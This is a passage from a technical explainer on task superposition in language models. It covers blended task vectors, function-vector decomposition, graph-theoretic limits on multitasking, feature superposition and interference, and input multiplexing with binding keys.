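The weighting in the last step is also rough. The network multiplies by $1/(1 + e^{1-2p})$, which equals 0.5 when $p = 0.5$, as it should, but 0.27 when $p = 0$, so a task with no examples in the prompt would still contribute at about a quarter of full strength. The researchers note that ReLUs could do the multiplication more accurately, but they omit that construction for brevity.

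They also say that the theorem shows that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, studied what training finds in a much simpler case. They trained a single attention layer on prompts in which each input came with several numerical outputs, each a different linear function of the input. The layer had to infer all the functions from the examples and apply them together. When it had more heads than tasks, the heads developed separate patterns for separate tasks, somewhat as in Theorem 1. When there were more tasks than heads, but fewer than twice as many, individual heads served several tasks at once.

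Separating tasks cleanly by head may therefore depend on having more heads than tasks. A language model can do far more tasks than it has heads, so it cannot give each task its own head. It could still use different heads for the three or four tasks in one prompt.

### Blending two instructions

The blended task vector needs only one copy of the machinery, which would carry out a mixed instruction.

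Xiong and colleagues looked for such an instruction in Llama-3 8B. For example, to get the task vector for copying the first of two numbers, they ran 100 prompts with 60 examples each, recorded the residual stream at the final "=", and averaged the results. They then patched this average into a run that had a query but no examples, trying each layer in turn to find where the model did the task best. The best layer was 14 for copying and adding, and 19 for translating numbers into French, German or Italian.

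Mixed prompts produced vectors that lay between those of the pure tasks. When a prompt mixed examples of two tasks, its vector was roughly on the line connecting the two pure vectors. With equal numbers of examples of three tasks, it was near the middle of the triangle formed by the three pure vectors. This pattern appeared in a two-dimensional projection chosen to separate the tasks, so the mixed vectors may also differ from the pure ones in directions that the projection hides.

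They then made blends by hand:

$$V_\lambda = \lambda V_A + (1-\lambda) V_B$$

When the researchers patched $V_\lambda$ into queries without examples, the model gave probability to both tasks' answers. For German and Italian translation, the two correct answers were usually the two most likely outputs, although wrong answers still had a large combined share of the probability. The blends led to more wrong answers than real mixed prompts did, so the researchers concluded that blending is not the full explanation. The probabilities also followed $\lambda$ less closely.

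A simple calculation suggests why a plain blend might fall short in both these ways. Suppose that everything after the patch were linear up to the final softmax. Blending the vectors would then average the two tasks' logits, which is not the same as averaging their probabilities. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the distributions for each task alone, the blend gives

$$p(y) \propto p_A(y)^{\lambda}\, p_B(y)^{1-\lambda}$$

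Suppose that, given either task alone, the model assigns probability 0.98 to that task's answer, 0.01 to the other task's answer and 0.01 to a wrong answer. The table compares the two kinds of averaging.

| Share of task A | Method | Answer A | Answer B | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Average the probabilities | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.010 |
| 50% | Average the logits | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.048 |
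| 75% | Average the probabilities | 0.738 | 0.253 | 0.010 |
| 75% | Average the logits | 0.882 | 0.089 | 0.028 |

Averaging the logits makes the wrong answer nearly five times as likely in the even mix, and in the uneven mix it cuts the minority answer from 25% to 9%. So even a model that carried out a blended instruction linearly would not produce the mixture in the formula. The experiment found the same two kinds of discrepancy, but real layers are not linear, so the calculation doesn't prove that averaging caused the discrepancies in the experiment.

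Some of the extra errors with blended vectors could also come from the patching itself rather than from blending. In a real prompt, the layers after the task vector can still attend to the examples, but the patched run has no examples. Even an unmixed vector can lose accuracy this way. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-7B on turning lower-case letters into capitals. It scored 100% with ten examples in the prompt and 91% with a task vector instead. On English to Italian it scored 84% and 78%, though on English to French the task vector did as well as the examples.

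### How examples add up to a task vector

If the model blends instructions, something has to do the blending. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, traced this step for function vectors, mainly in Google's Gemma 2 2B. They defined a prompt's function vector as the sum of the outputs of certain attention heads at the last token. To isolate the contribution $v_i$ of one example, they masked attention so that the last token could attend only to that example and the query. They then fitted the full vector as a weighted sum:

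$$v_{\text{FV}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

The weights $w_i$ depended on an example's position in the prompt and were the same for every prompt in a batch. The fitted and actual vectors had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 means the same direction, and the fit explained at least 87.5% of the variance on average. When the researchers injected the fitted vector into prompts without examples, it had most of the effect of the actual vector.

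This suggests how a blend could arise in a mixed prompt. If all examples of task A contribute roughly the same vector $v_A$, and all examples of task B contribute $v_B$, the sum reduces to

$$v_{\text{FV}} \approx W_A v_A + W_B v_B$$

where $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the total weights of each task's examples. With equal weights, the ratio of $W_A$ to $W_B$ is just the ratio of the numbers of examples. That would explain why the small GPT-2 model followed the proportions instead of settling on the likelier task.

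The weights are often unequal, though. In ordinary prompts, the function-vector heads gave more attention to later examples. In other prompts, Wang and colleagues mixed examples that fit only the intended task with ambiguous ones that also fit another, such as copying the input unchanged. The heads then gave more attention to the unambiguous examples. In one task, three of the ten examples were unambiguous. They got 61% of the attention in the intact model, but only 32%, about an even share, when the researchers prevented examples from attending to one another. So earlier layers seem to compare the examples and give the informative ones more weight. This could be one reason why the large models split their probability unevenly in prompts with equal numbers of examples, although nobody has tested it in those prompts.

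Wang and colleagues used ambiguous prompts that each had one intended task. They suggest that their findings may help explain task superposition, but they did not decompose function vectors from prompts with several tasks. Their results show that the heads that form the vector mostly add their contributions rather than selecting one task. They explicitly leave open whether tasks compete in later layers.

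A task vector may also contain more than an instruction. *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components* (2026) studies classification tasks, where the model chooses one of a few labels. It splits the change in the hidden state when the prompt includes task information into two components based on the candidate labels' unembedding vectors, plus a remainder. To the extent that a task vector already points towards particular output tokens, a blend of two vectors would carry parts of the possible answers as well as two instructions.

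### What a single vector leaves out

A prompt that mixes tasks can still have a single correct answer. Suppose some examples turn lower-case letters into capitals and others do the reverse. The query "D" has only one correct answer, "d", because the input shows which direction applies. Dong and colleagues used such two-way tasks to test how much a task vector can hold.

They propose that an injected task vector works like a single example, formed as a weighted combination of the original ones. In the simplified transformers they analyse, which use attention without a softmax, the model can learn only a rank-one matrix $W = ab^\top$ from one example. Such a matrix turns every input into a multiple of the same vector $a$. A two-way task requires $Wx = y$ and $Wy = x$, so both $x$ and $y$ would have to be multiples of $a$. Since $W$ scales every multiple of $a$ by the same number $c$, we get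 $y = cx$ and $x = cy$. Then $c^2 = 1$, so $y$ can only be $x$ or $-x$.

Llama-7B behaved much as this predicts. Given ten examples of the two-way letter task, it answered every query correctly. With a task vector in place of the examples, it scored 55%, usually finding the right letter but not the right case. Task vectors worked well for copying (98%) and fairly well for antonyms (73%), tasks that correspond roughly to $y = x$ and $y = -x$. On two-way translation, the model scored 35–47% with task vectors, but it found the task hard even with full prompts, scoring only 54–70%.

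These results are evidence against the simplest version of the blending hypothesis, in which the whole prompt acts through one averaged instruction. On the two-way letter task, the model could not choose between the two directions with the injected vector, as one would expect of a blend, but it could with the examples in its prompt. With the examples, it must have used something that the vector lacked, perhaps by attending to them again in later layers or by forming several vectors at different positions. Additional vectors helped slightly in the larger Llama-13B, where injecting one at every arrow in a four-example prompt raised accuracy on two-way tasks from 67% to 73%, compared with 70% for a single vector.

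Another problem for a single vector is that a model may learn different parts of a task at different depths. In *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 15 two-step tasks, such as finding a word's antonym and then capitalising it. The examples showed only the input and the final answer, for instance "fast" and "Slow". The researchers blocked all attention to the examples from a chosen layer onwards, then gradually moved that layer deeper. When the block started early, the four models they tested often gave the result of only one step. As it moved deeper, accuracy on this intermediate answer fell and accuracy on the final answer rose. The models seem to have learned one step's rule at an earlier layer than the other's.

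The logit lens showed the model carrying out the steps in a similar order. In Llama-3.1-8B, the intermediate answer was strongest in the middle layers, and the final answer overtook it a few layers later. These are successive steps of one computation rather than two computations at once, but they show that information about a task can keep arriving over many layers, so a vector taken from one layer may contain only part of it.

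Yang and colleagues also patched the average activation from a two-step prompt into prompts for each step alone. They measured how much of the benefit of real examples the patch recovered, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). For antonym-then-capitalise, the patch recovered 0.92 of the benefit for antonyms but only 0.24 for capitalising. Across six representative tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 0.66. The researchers chose the best layer separately for each step, so this average does not mean that a single vector held both instructions at that strength.

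The blends in Llama-3 8B may have avoided this problem because they only combined pairs of tasks with the same best layer, such as German and Italian translation. Mixing copying, whose best layer is 14, with translation, whose best layer is 19, would be a harder test.

### From one blend to several answers

A mix of the task vectors for "translate into German" and "translate into Italian" contains neither translation of the input word. Later layers have to produce both translations at the same position and give each the right probability. Researchers understand this part of task superposition least.

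A very small model shows how the step can work for a single task. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, which are random processes where the next state depends only on the current one. To predict well, the model had to recognise which chain it was seeing. In one phase of training it did so with a circuit that they traced and summarised in two equations:

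$$\varphi_n = \text{mean of } \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i) \text{ over all } i \le n, \qquad \text{prediction} = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

The first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states as a vector $\lambda$. An attention head in the second layer averages these vectors into a task vector $\varphi_n$, and the last MLP, $\psi$, combines it with the current state $s_n$ to predict the next state. Replacing the task vector with one from another chain made the model predict according to that chain.

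Because $\varphi_n$ is an average, a sequence taken half from one chain and half from another would give a vector about halfway between the two chains' vectors. But $\psi$ is nonlinear, so its output for that vector may not be halfway between its outputs for the two chains. The experiments swapped whole task vectors and did not test blends.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, did test them in small models trained on dice rolls, Markov chains and linear regression. They found that the hidden state $h_t$ in the middle layers was close to a sum of three parts:

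$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average state at that position, $\nu_{s_t}$ encodes the current token, and the $\theta_k$ are the task vectors. The weights $\beta_{t,k}$ are never negative and sum to one. Yan and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, two more transformer blocks are enough to turn such a state into the right mixture of predictions. In effect, the blocks look up what each task predicts for the current token and average those predictions using the weights $\beta_{t,k}$. Like Theorem 1, this is an existence proof, but the tasks share a vector instead of each needing a separate copy of the network.

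The small models seemed to have learned something similar. Blending the task vectors with random weights moved the output towards the corresponding mixture of predictions. The output's KL divergence from that mixture fell from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains and from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice. Blends that assigned the weights to the wrong task vectors did not work. In these models, then, a blended task vector causes a roughly proportional mixture of predictions.

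This result is hard to extend to mixed prompts in language models for two reasons. First, every training sequence came from a single source, and the weights tracked the Bayesian probability that each source had produced it. With a mixed prompt, that probability can differ widely from the share of examples, as the 30-to-20 example shows, and the small GPT-2 model followed the shares. Second, the evidence from pretrained language models is only observational. For instance, Yan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct statements by one of three personas, and the weight on that persona's vector rose from one third with no statements to 0.95 with 128. They did not steer the model with a blend of personas.

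The simple sum also failed to hold in the last layers of some small models. In the final layer of the Markov-chain model, about half of the variation that depended on task and token came from their interaction, meaning the effect of the task differed from token to token. Some interaction is necessary, since the right prediction depends on the task and the token together. But the researchers leave open how the last layers, where the answers form, re-encode the task.

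A single neuron illustrates the difficulty. Suppose that it should help to produce the German word for seven. Let $t$ be the strength of the instruction "German" and $q$ the strength of the input "seven", both equal to 1 when fully present. The neuron outputs

$$\max(0,\; t + q - b)$$

If $b = 1$ and $q = 1$, the output equals $t$, so an instruction at half strength gives half the output. But this neuron has no protection against interference. If there is no German instruction and an unrelated computation adds 0.2 to its input, it outputs 0.2. Raising $b$ to 1.3 removes that error, but a full-strength instruction then gives 0.7 and a half-strength one gives 0.2, which is 29% as much. A quarter-strength instruction gives 0.

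A threshold that protects one computation from noise can therefore erase a task that makes up only a small share of the prompt. Yet Llama-3 70B assigned probabilities of 11% and 13% to its two least likely answers to "91 + 83". Large models might avoid the problem by strengthening weak instructions before they reach these neurons, by using neurons with low thresholds and correcting errors elsewhere, or by having later layers attend to each task's examples separately. Any of these methods could use a different group of neurons for each task or neurons that several tasks share.

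To give two answers probabilities in the ratio 3 to 1, the model has to make their logits differ by $\log 3$, or about 1.1, whatever the tasks are. In the earlier calculation, a 75/25 blend of logits produced a difference of about 2.3 and a ratio of almost 10 to 1. Large models come closer than that to the right proportions on at least some mixtures, so some as yet unidentified component must correct the difference or avoid creating it.

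## When tasks conflict because they share units

Two tasks that use the same neurons may interfere with each other. Cognitive and computer scientists developed a theory of such conflicts, originally to explain why people can walk while talking but can't plan a grocery list while doing mental arithmetic. The theory uses a map of which tasks share which inputs and outputs to predict how many tasks a network can run in one forward pass.

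### Tasks as edges in a graph

In the Stroop test, a person sees a colour word printed in ink of another colour, such as "GREEN" in red, and has to name the ink. Musslick, Saxe and colleagues, in *On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control*, extend the test to four tasks:

| Task | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Name the ink | Colour | Speech |
| Read the word aloud | Word | Speech |
| Press a button for the ink | Colour | Hand |
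| Press a button for the word | Word | Hand |

This can be drawn as a graph with two input points, two output points and four edges, one for each task. Two tasks can run together only if they share neither an input nor an output, and no third task links the input of one to the output of the other. If every pair in a set of tasks meets these conditions, the set is an induced matching. The size of the largest induced matching is the most tasks the network can run at once.

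The four tasks make six pairs, four of which share an input or an output. The other two pairs share neither but still fail. Naming the ink while pressing a button for the word fails because reading aloud links the word to speech. Reading the word aloud while pressing a button for the ink fails because naming the ink links the colour to speech. Only one of the four tasks can therefore run safely at a time. Adding a fifth task with its own input and output, such as tapping a foot to a beat, would raise the limit to two.

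The rule about third tasks follows from how the model selects a task. An instruction makes the hidden units for the task's input and the output units for its response more sensitive. To name the ink and press a button for the word, the network has to make the colour, word, speech and hand units more sensitive. Reading the word and pressing a button for the ink requires the same settings, so both the word and the ink colour reach the speech units. A blend of two task vectors in a language model could fail in the same way if each vector specified its input and output separately.

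Giving each task its own hidden units removes the conflict, because the units for naming the ink then connect only to speech, but the network needs four groups of hidden units instead of two.

### How capacity falls as tasks share more

In *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Multitasking*, Alon, Cohen and colleagues (2017) studied how much shared units limit the number of tasks a large network can run at once. They considered graphs with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs, each used by $d$ tasks, where $d$ is called the degree.

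The largest induced matching can overstate how well a network runs tasks together, since a network with many compatible tasks may also contain a group that interfere badly. Alon and colleagues therefore defined capacity, $\alpha$, as the fraction of a set of tasks that the network can always run together, whichever set is chosen, as long as no two tasks in it share an input or output.

They proved that every such graph, however its edges are arranged, has a set of $n$ tasks of which at most

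$$\frac{9n}{\sqrt{d}}$$

can run together. If each input serves 8,100 tasks, this is 10% of the set. If each input serves fewer than 81, the formula gives more than $n$ and rules nothing out. The theorem is therefore about how capacity scales, and says little about small networks.

The square root comes from a counting argument. There are at least $(d/e)^n$ ways to choose $n$ tasks that use every input and output once, where $e$ is about 2.718. There are at most $(e/\alpha)^{2\alpha n}$ conflict-free sets of $\alpha n$ tasks, and each fits into at most roughly $(d/e)^{(1-\alpha)n}$ of the full sets. On average, then, a full set contains at most about

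$$\left(\frac{e^3}{\alpha^2 d}\right)^{\alpha n}$$

conflict-free sets of that size. When $\alpha$ is well above $\sqrt{e^3/d}$, this average is less than one, so at least one full set contains none.

The bound is weaker when some inputs and outputs serve many more tasks than others. Capacity then has to shrink towards zero only once the average degree is well above $\log n$. Alon and colleagues constructed uneven graphs, with an average degree that grows like $\log \log n$, that can always run nearly a third of any requested set of tasks. Extra layers make the bound stricter. With one layer between the inputs and outputs, capacity falls at least as fast as $d^{-2/3}$, instead of $d^{-1/2}$.

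Locally sparse graphs, which have few edges within any small group of points, do much better on small sets of tasks. To see why, we can draw a new graph with one point for each requested task and a line between any two tasks that a third task links. A safe set is a group of points with no lines between them, and local sparsity limits the number of lines. If the original graph has no short cycles, the new graph for a small set has no cycles. Its points can then be coloured black and white so that no line joins two points of the same colour. One colour covers at least half of the points, so at least half of the tasks can run together.

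This guarantee holds for sets of up to roughly $\log n / \log d$ tasks. If a network contains a chain like naming the ink, reading the word and pressing a button for the word, it can't guarantee more than half, because only one of the two tasks at the ends of the chain can run. A lower guarantee allows larger sets. Some graphs can always run a tenth of any set of up to about $n/d^{1.4}$ tasks. These results about small sets are more relevant than the theorem about $n$ tasks to a model that has to do three or four things in one pass.

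### Tests on trained networks

In *Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* (2017), Petri, Musslick and colleagues tested whether such a graph predicts what a trained network can do. They first turned the task graph into a dependency graph, with a point for each task and a line between any two that conflict for either reason. The largest group of points with no lines between them is the largest safe set, and its size is called the independence number. For the four Stroop tasks, all six possible lines are present, so the independence number is 1.

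The researchers trained 480 small networks, each with a hidden layer of 100 units, on between 4 and 30 tasks. During training, each network did one task at a time. The researchers then recorded the average activity for each task and counted two tasks as sharing a representation if their averages correlated above 0.8 in the hidden or output layer. This gave them a dependency graph. They used its independence number, which is the size of the largest set of tasks with no edges between them, to predict how many tasks the network could do at once. To test the prediction, they switched on several tasks together and looked for the largest set that the network could do with at least 90% accuracy. The prediction was almost always right.

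So measurements of single tasks were enough to predict how many tasks would run together. But the researchers had fixed some of the weights in advance so that tasks with the same input had to use the same hidden units. The experiment therefore shows that the graph predicts conflict when sharing is forced, but not how much networks share units when all their weights are learned.

The final version of the paper, *Topological limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* (2021), addressed this. In 400 networks with forced sharing, accuracy again dropped just after the predicted number of tasks. In another 400 networks that learned all their weights, the capacity predicted from the graph was too high and served only as an upper limit. The same was true of 290 networks with two hidden layers. In these, giving each task separate units in both layers helped less than one might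 expect. Accuracy fell at about 3.4 tasks on average with separate units, and at about 2.9 when tasks with the same input shared units in both layers.

The independence number also describes only the best possible choice of tasks. Petri and colleagues estimated the odds for a random choice. In simplified form, if a fraction $q$ of all pairs conflict, then $\gamma$ randomly chosen tasks are all compatible with probability of about

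$$(1-q)^{\gamma(\gamma-1)/2}$$

With $q = 0.2$, this is 80% for two tasks, 11% for five and 0.004% for ten. The formula does not depend on the size of the network, so a larger network with the same share of conflicting pairs is no better at running randomly chosen tasks, although its best set is larger. The limit was even stricter in 182 trained networks. As more tasks were switched on, the average number done accurately eventually fell towards zero, so the extra tasks also disrupted ones that would otherwise have worked.

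### Why networks share units anyway

Sharing makes learning faster. If several tasks use the same hidden units for an input, practice on any one of them improves weights that the others also use. Musslick, Saxe and colleagues (2017), in *Multitasking Capability Versus Learning Efficiency in Neural Network Architectures*, calculated the size of this benefit for a simplified network with $M$ inputs and $M$ outputs. The outputs are divided into $Q$ groups, each with its own hidden units, so that up to $Q$ tasks can run at once. The number of training steps $t$ then follows

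$$t^2 \propto \frac{Q}{M}$$

Going from one task at a time to four therefore doubles the training time. It also requires four times as many hidden units.

The researchers found the same trade-off in simulations of more realistic networks that learned nine tasks. They varied how similar the initial weights for different tasks were. When the tasks relied on the same input features, networks with similar initial weights learned faster but were worse at doing two tasks together. When the tasks had less in common, similar weights helped learning less but still harmed multitasking. Which arrangement is better depends on the demands of the environment, and *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) treats the choice as an optimisation problem.

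Ravi, Musslick and colleagues (2020) later extended the result to deeper networks in *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask*. They trained convolutional networks, which are designed for images, on data from a simulated drone over an ocean. The networks had two inputs, a GPS position and a camera image, and two outputs, a location in the image and a type of object, such as a whale or a boat. Each pairing of an input with an output is a task, which gives four tasks with the same graph as the four Stroop tasks. The researchers varied the share of hidden units that the tasks had in common from 0% to 100%. With more overlap, the networks learned faster but made more errors when they did two tasks in one pass.

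Even at 0% overlap, the networks made some extra errors when doing two tasks at once. Ravi and colleagues concluded that training on single tasks had left some interference that shared units did not explain. Separate units may therefore not be enough if a network has never had to use them together.

In a second experiment, the networks started with highly shared units, and training could change how much they shared. The more often they were trained on two tasks at once, the more their representations of different tasks separated, especially in later layers, and the more slowly they learned. Sharing thus depends partly on what training rewards, and training on one task at a time doesn't reward keeping tasks separate.

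Language models are trained to do some computations simultaneously, because training rewards computation at one position both for predicting the next token and for helping to predict later ones. They may have learned to separate computations that they often need together, while rarer combinations may still interfere with each other. None of these experiments tested this in a language model.

### What counts as a shared unit

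In these small networks, conflict follows almost directly from how Musslick and colleagues define sharing in their work on cognitive control. They say that two tasks share a representation if they use the same set of units but need different units in it to be active at the same time. The units for an input such as colour can represent only one colour at a time, and each output can give only one response. The definition is reasonable for a system with a few broad representations that each hold one value.

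Even then, the prediction depends on which representations one counts. Musslick and colleagues describe a 1975 experiment in which people learned to repeat speech aloud while typing out a written text. Typing the speech while reading the text aloud was almost impossible, even though the inputs and outputs were the same. A graph that shows only inputs and outputs predicts conflict in both cases, because people can do all four tasks separately. Musslick and colleagues explain the difference by the representations between input and output. Repeating speech needs only a representation of sounds, and copying text needs only a representation of spelling, but typing speech and reading aloud each need both.

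Conflict can also be partial, although Alon and colleagues and Petri and colleagues both treat it as all or nothing in their mathematics. *A Formal Approach to Modeling the Cost of Cognitive Control* (2017) shows that a third task can impair mainly one of the two tasks it links. Suppose someone names the ink color of a word while pressing a button to identify the word. The third task, reading aloud, sends the word to speech, so it interferes with naming the color. It sends nothing to the hand, so the button press could still be correct.

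Mixed prompts in language models don't fit the theory neatly either. When Llama-3 70B gave probability to "174" and to the French and Spanish words for it, all the tasks shared both their input and their output, so no two of them could run together under the theory. But the theory allows only one response per output, while a next-token distribution can give weight to several answers. The limit applies again when the model writes a token, because it can write only one at a time.

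The choice of unit matters even more inside a language model. If each MLP block counts as one unit, the theory predicts that almost no tasks can run together, because the circuits Li and Subramani found for different tasks overlap mainly in these blocks. The theory predicts far fewer conflicts if each neuron counts as a unit instead.

Musslick and colleagues note that their results also apply to features spread over many units, provided the features are orthogonal. On that reading, two tasks can use all the same neurons without sharing a representation. The correlation test that Petri and colleagues used could miss this. Suppose each of four neurons has the same average activity in both tasks, but one task's signal varies along $(1, 1, -1, -1)$ and the other's along $(1, -1, 1, -1)$. The averages are perfectly correlated, so the test would indicate a conflict. But the dot product of the two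 directions is zero, so a linear readout could recover each signal without error. Petri and colleagues acknowledge that averages may not reveal whether tasks share representations of individual features.

The theory also doesn't account for how often signals occur together. Suppose a neuron carries 100 signals, each active independently on one input in 1,000. If each signal were a task, the dependency graph would connect all 4,950 pairs, and the predicted capacity would be one task. Yet when any one signal is active, the chance that another is active too is only about 9%, so sharing the neuron is usually harmless. If a prompt does require two of the signals at once, the damage depends on how much their directions overlap across all the neurons they use.

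## Keeping signals apart with nearly orthogonal directions and binding

A high-dimensional space can hold many signals in directions that barely overlap. A space of 4,096 dimensions has only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can fit vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features a layer can store can grow exponentially with the number of neurons when the next layer reads them with simple dot products.

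### Why rare features can share dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* tested whether training would find such arrangements. Its small networks take a list of feature values $x$, compress it into a shorter vector $h$, and try to restore the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature. With five features and two dimensions, which features the network stored depended on how often they were active. When they were active all the time, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was active only 5% of the time and all were equally important, it stored all five, arranged as a regular pentagon.

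An even smaller case shows why rarity helps. Suppose two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. The network reads the first as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\text{ReLU}(-h)$. This works when only one feature is active, but when both are, $h$ is zero and both seem absent. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate that if each feature is active independently with probability $p$, this error occurs with probability $p^2$. At $p = 0.01$, that is one input in 10,000. The ReLU is essential because a linear readout recovers at most half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

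This kind of storage preserves features that appear alone but loses some combinations. For example, three features can share a plane at angles of 120 degrees, and a ReLU readout recovers any one of them exactly when it is active alone. But if all three are equally active, their vectors add up to zero, so no readout can distinguish that state from one where nothing is active.

Nobody has established how much large language models rely on superposition. Barez and colleagues call superposition a hypothesis and point out that a neuron can respond to unrelated features for other reasons. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues tried to measure it in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) by estimating how many features a layer effectively uses per neuron. Networks trained on algorithmic tasks used no more than about one feature per neuron, probably because the features in those tasks are almost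 always active. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, this estimate was highest in the early MLPs.

### How large the interference is

The interference between two random unit vectors $u$ and $v$ in $d$ dimensions depends on their dot product, which is a sum of $d$ terms $u_i v_i$, each with mean zero and variance $1/d^2$. The sum therefore has variance $1/d$ and typical size $1/\sqrt{d}$. With $d = 4096$, the typical size is 1/64, or about 0.016, which corresponds to an angle of about 89 degrees.

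Now suppose that $k$ other features are active at strength 1 while a component reads along $u_i$. It gets

$$u_i \cdot x = a_i + \sum_{j=1}^{k} u_i \cdot u_j$$

where $a_i$ is the correct value. The sum contains $k$ errors with random signs and variance $1/d$ each, so its typical size is

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}$$

For $d = 4096$ and $k = 40$, this is about 0.10, so a signal of strength 1 is easy to recognise. For $k = 1000$, it is about 0.49. The last column of the table gives the results for a model that stores a million features and counts a feature as present when its reading is above 0.5.

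| Active features | Typical error | Inactive features that seem present, out of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07 | None |
| 40 | 0.10 | Usually none |
| 100 | 0.16 | About 700 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | About 156,000 |

The total number of stored features doesn't appear in the formula. It matters only because more features create more chances of a false alarm, and the width needed to prevent false alarms grows with the logarithm of the total. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, found the same pattern in trained toy networks with 10,000 features. Narrow networks dropped some features entirely. The width needed to store all $n$ features, with an average of $E$ active at once, grew roughly as $E \log(n/E)$.

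By this estimate, a second computation adds little error. If each computation keeps 20 features active, running two instead of one raises the typical error from 0.07 to 0.10, but running fifty would raise it enough to obscure the signals.

Training cannot reduce the average overlap much below the random level. For $n$ unit vectors, the average squared dot product is at least

$$\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}$$

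With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, this is already 99.6% of $1/d$. Training can still determine which features overlap. Shi and colleagues note that features that rarely occur together can point in opposite directions with little interference. Two tasks that rarely coincided in training could therefore interfere more than the estimate suggests.

The estimate also assumes that the errors have random signs and partly cancel. If 40 errors of 1/64 all had the same sign, they would add up to 0.63. Shi and colleagues report that a fixed linear readout needs a width that grows nearly as $k^2$ to work for every combination of $k$ active features. A decoder that searches for the few active features that best explain the whole vector needs a width proportional to $k$, apart from a logarithmic factor, but the search takes much more computation than one dot product per feature.

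Real features are not random directions either. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) found that when features tend to occur together, a network can arrange them so that their overlap strengthens the correct readings. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes this structural interference, which exists because concepts are related, from incidental interference. This suggests the formula is most likely to be too optimistic when two computations concern similar things, such as two different sums.

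### The binding problem

Two similar computations cause a further problem that near-orthogonality cannot solve. Suppose that a model has to represent a green square and a blue circle in one vector. If it simply adds the four features, it gets

$$u_{\text{green}} + u_{\text{square}} + u_{\text{blue}} + u_{\text{circle}}$$

A blue square and a green circle give the same sum as a blue circle and a green square. The binding problem is that the vector doesn't record which colour goes with which shape, even if the four directions are perfectly orthogonal and every readout is exact. A model that adds 20 and 7 while subtracting 3 from 50 likewise has to keep track of which numbers belong to which operation.

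A network could keep the two objects at different token positions. It could also have separate directions for the same feature in different roles, such as "green, first object" and "green, second object". Or it could use a key to transform all of one object's features before adding the two objects' representations together.

### Mixing inputs with keys

Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2023), in *MIMONets*, used keys to make a network process several inputs in one pass. The procedure has four steps:

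1. Bind each input to its own random key. In the simplest version, the key $a$ is a list of $+1$s and $-1$s, and binding multiplies the input by it entry by entry.
2. Add the bound inputs: $s = a_1 \odot x_1 + a_2 \odot x_2$, where $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The result is no longer than a single input.
3. Run the network once on $s$.
4. Unbind the output with a separate key for each input to recover the separate results.

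Leaving out the network in step 3 makes it easier to see why this works. Multiplying $s$ by the first key again gives

$$a_1 \odot s = x_1 + (a_1 \odot a_2) \odot x_2$$

because $a_1 \odot a_1$ is a list of ones. The first input comes back intact. The second has random sign flips, so a readout for any feature of the first input picks up only a small random error from it. Keys also solve the problem of the green square, because swapping the colours now changes the sum.

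The method would still work exactly with a linear network included, because applying a linear function to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each term and adding the results. Real networks are not linear, so Menet and colleagues trained theirs to keep the inputs apart. They penalised weights that changed the angles between vectors, used a milder version of the ReLU, and learned the unbinding keys during training.

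Their image classifier, MIMOConv, processes the images separately in the first layer and then mixes them. They compared it with an ordinary network of similar design on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 categories.

| Network | Images per pass | Billions of multiply-adds per image | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 5.25 | 96.8% | 81.6% |
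| MIMOConv | 1 | 5.34 | 97.5% | 83.2% |
| MIMOConv | 2 | 2.67 | 96.9% | 82.3% |
| MIMOConv | 4 | 1.33 | 95.6% | 78.4% |

With two images per pass, MIMOConv is about twice as fast as the ordinary network and slightly more accurate. The accuracy gain comes from MIMOConv's design, since it is even more accurate with one image per pass. Accuracy is 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points lower with two images than with one, and 1.9 to 4.8 points lower with four.

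*DataMUX* (Murahari, Jimenez and colleagues, 2022) had already reported much larger numbers for text. The system applies a different fixed random transformation to each sentence, averages the results and runs a transformer on the average. A final network separates the answers. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, processing 20 inputs at once increased throughput 11 times and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. With 40 inputs, throughput rose 18 times and accuracy fell by less than 4 points.

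Menet and colleagues argue that the language tasks in that study don't really require attention. An attention head computes one score for each pair of positions. If it receives two mixed inputs, with queries $q_1$ and $q_2$ and keys $k_1$ and $k_2$, the score is roughly

$$(q_1 + q_2)\cdot(k_1 + k_2) \approx q_1\cdot k_1 + q_2\cdot k_2$$

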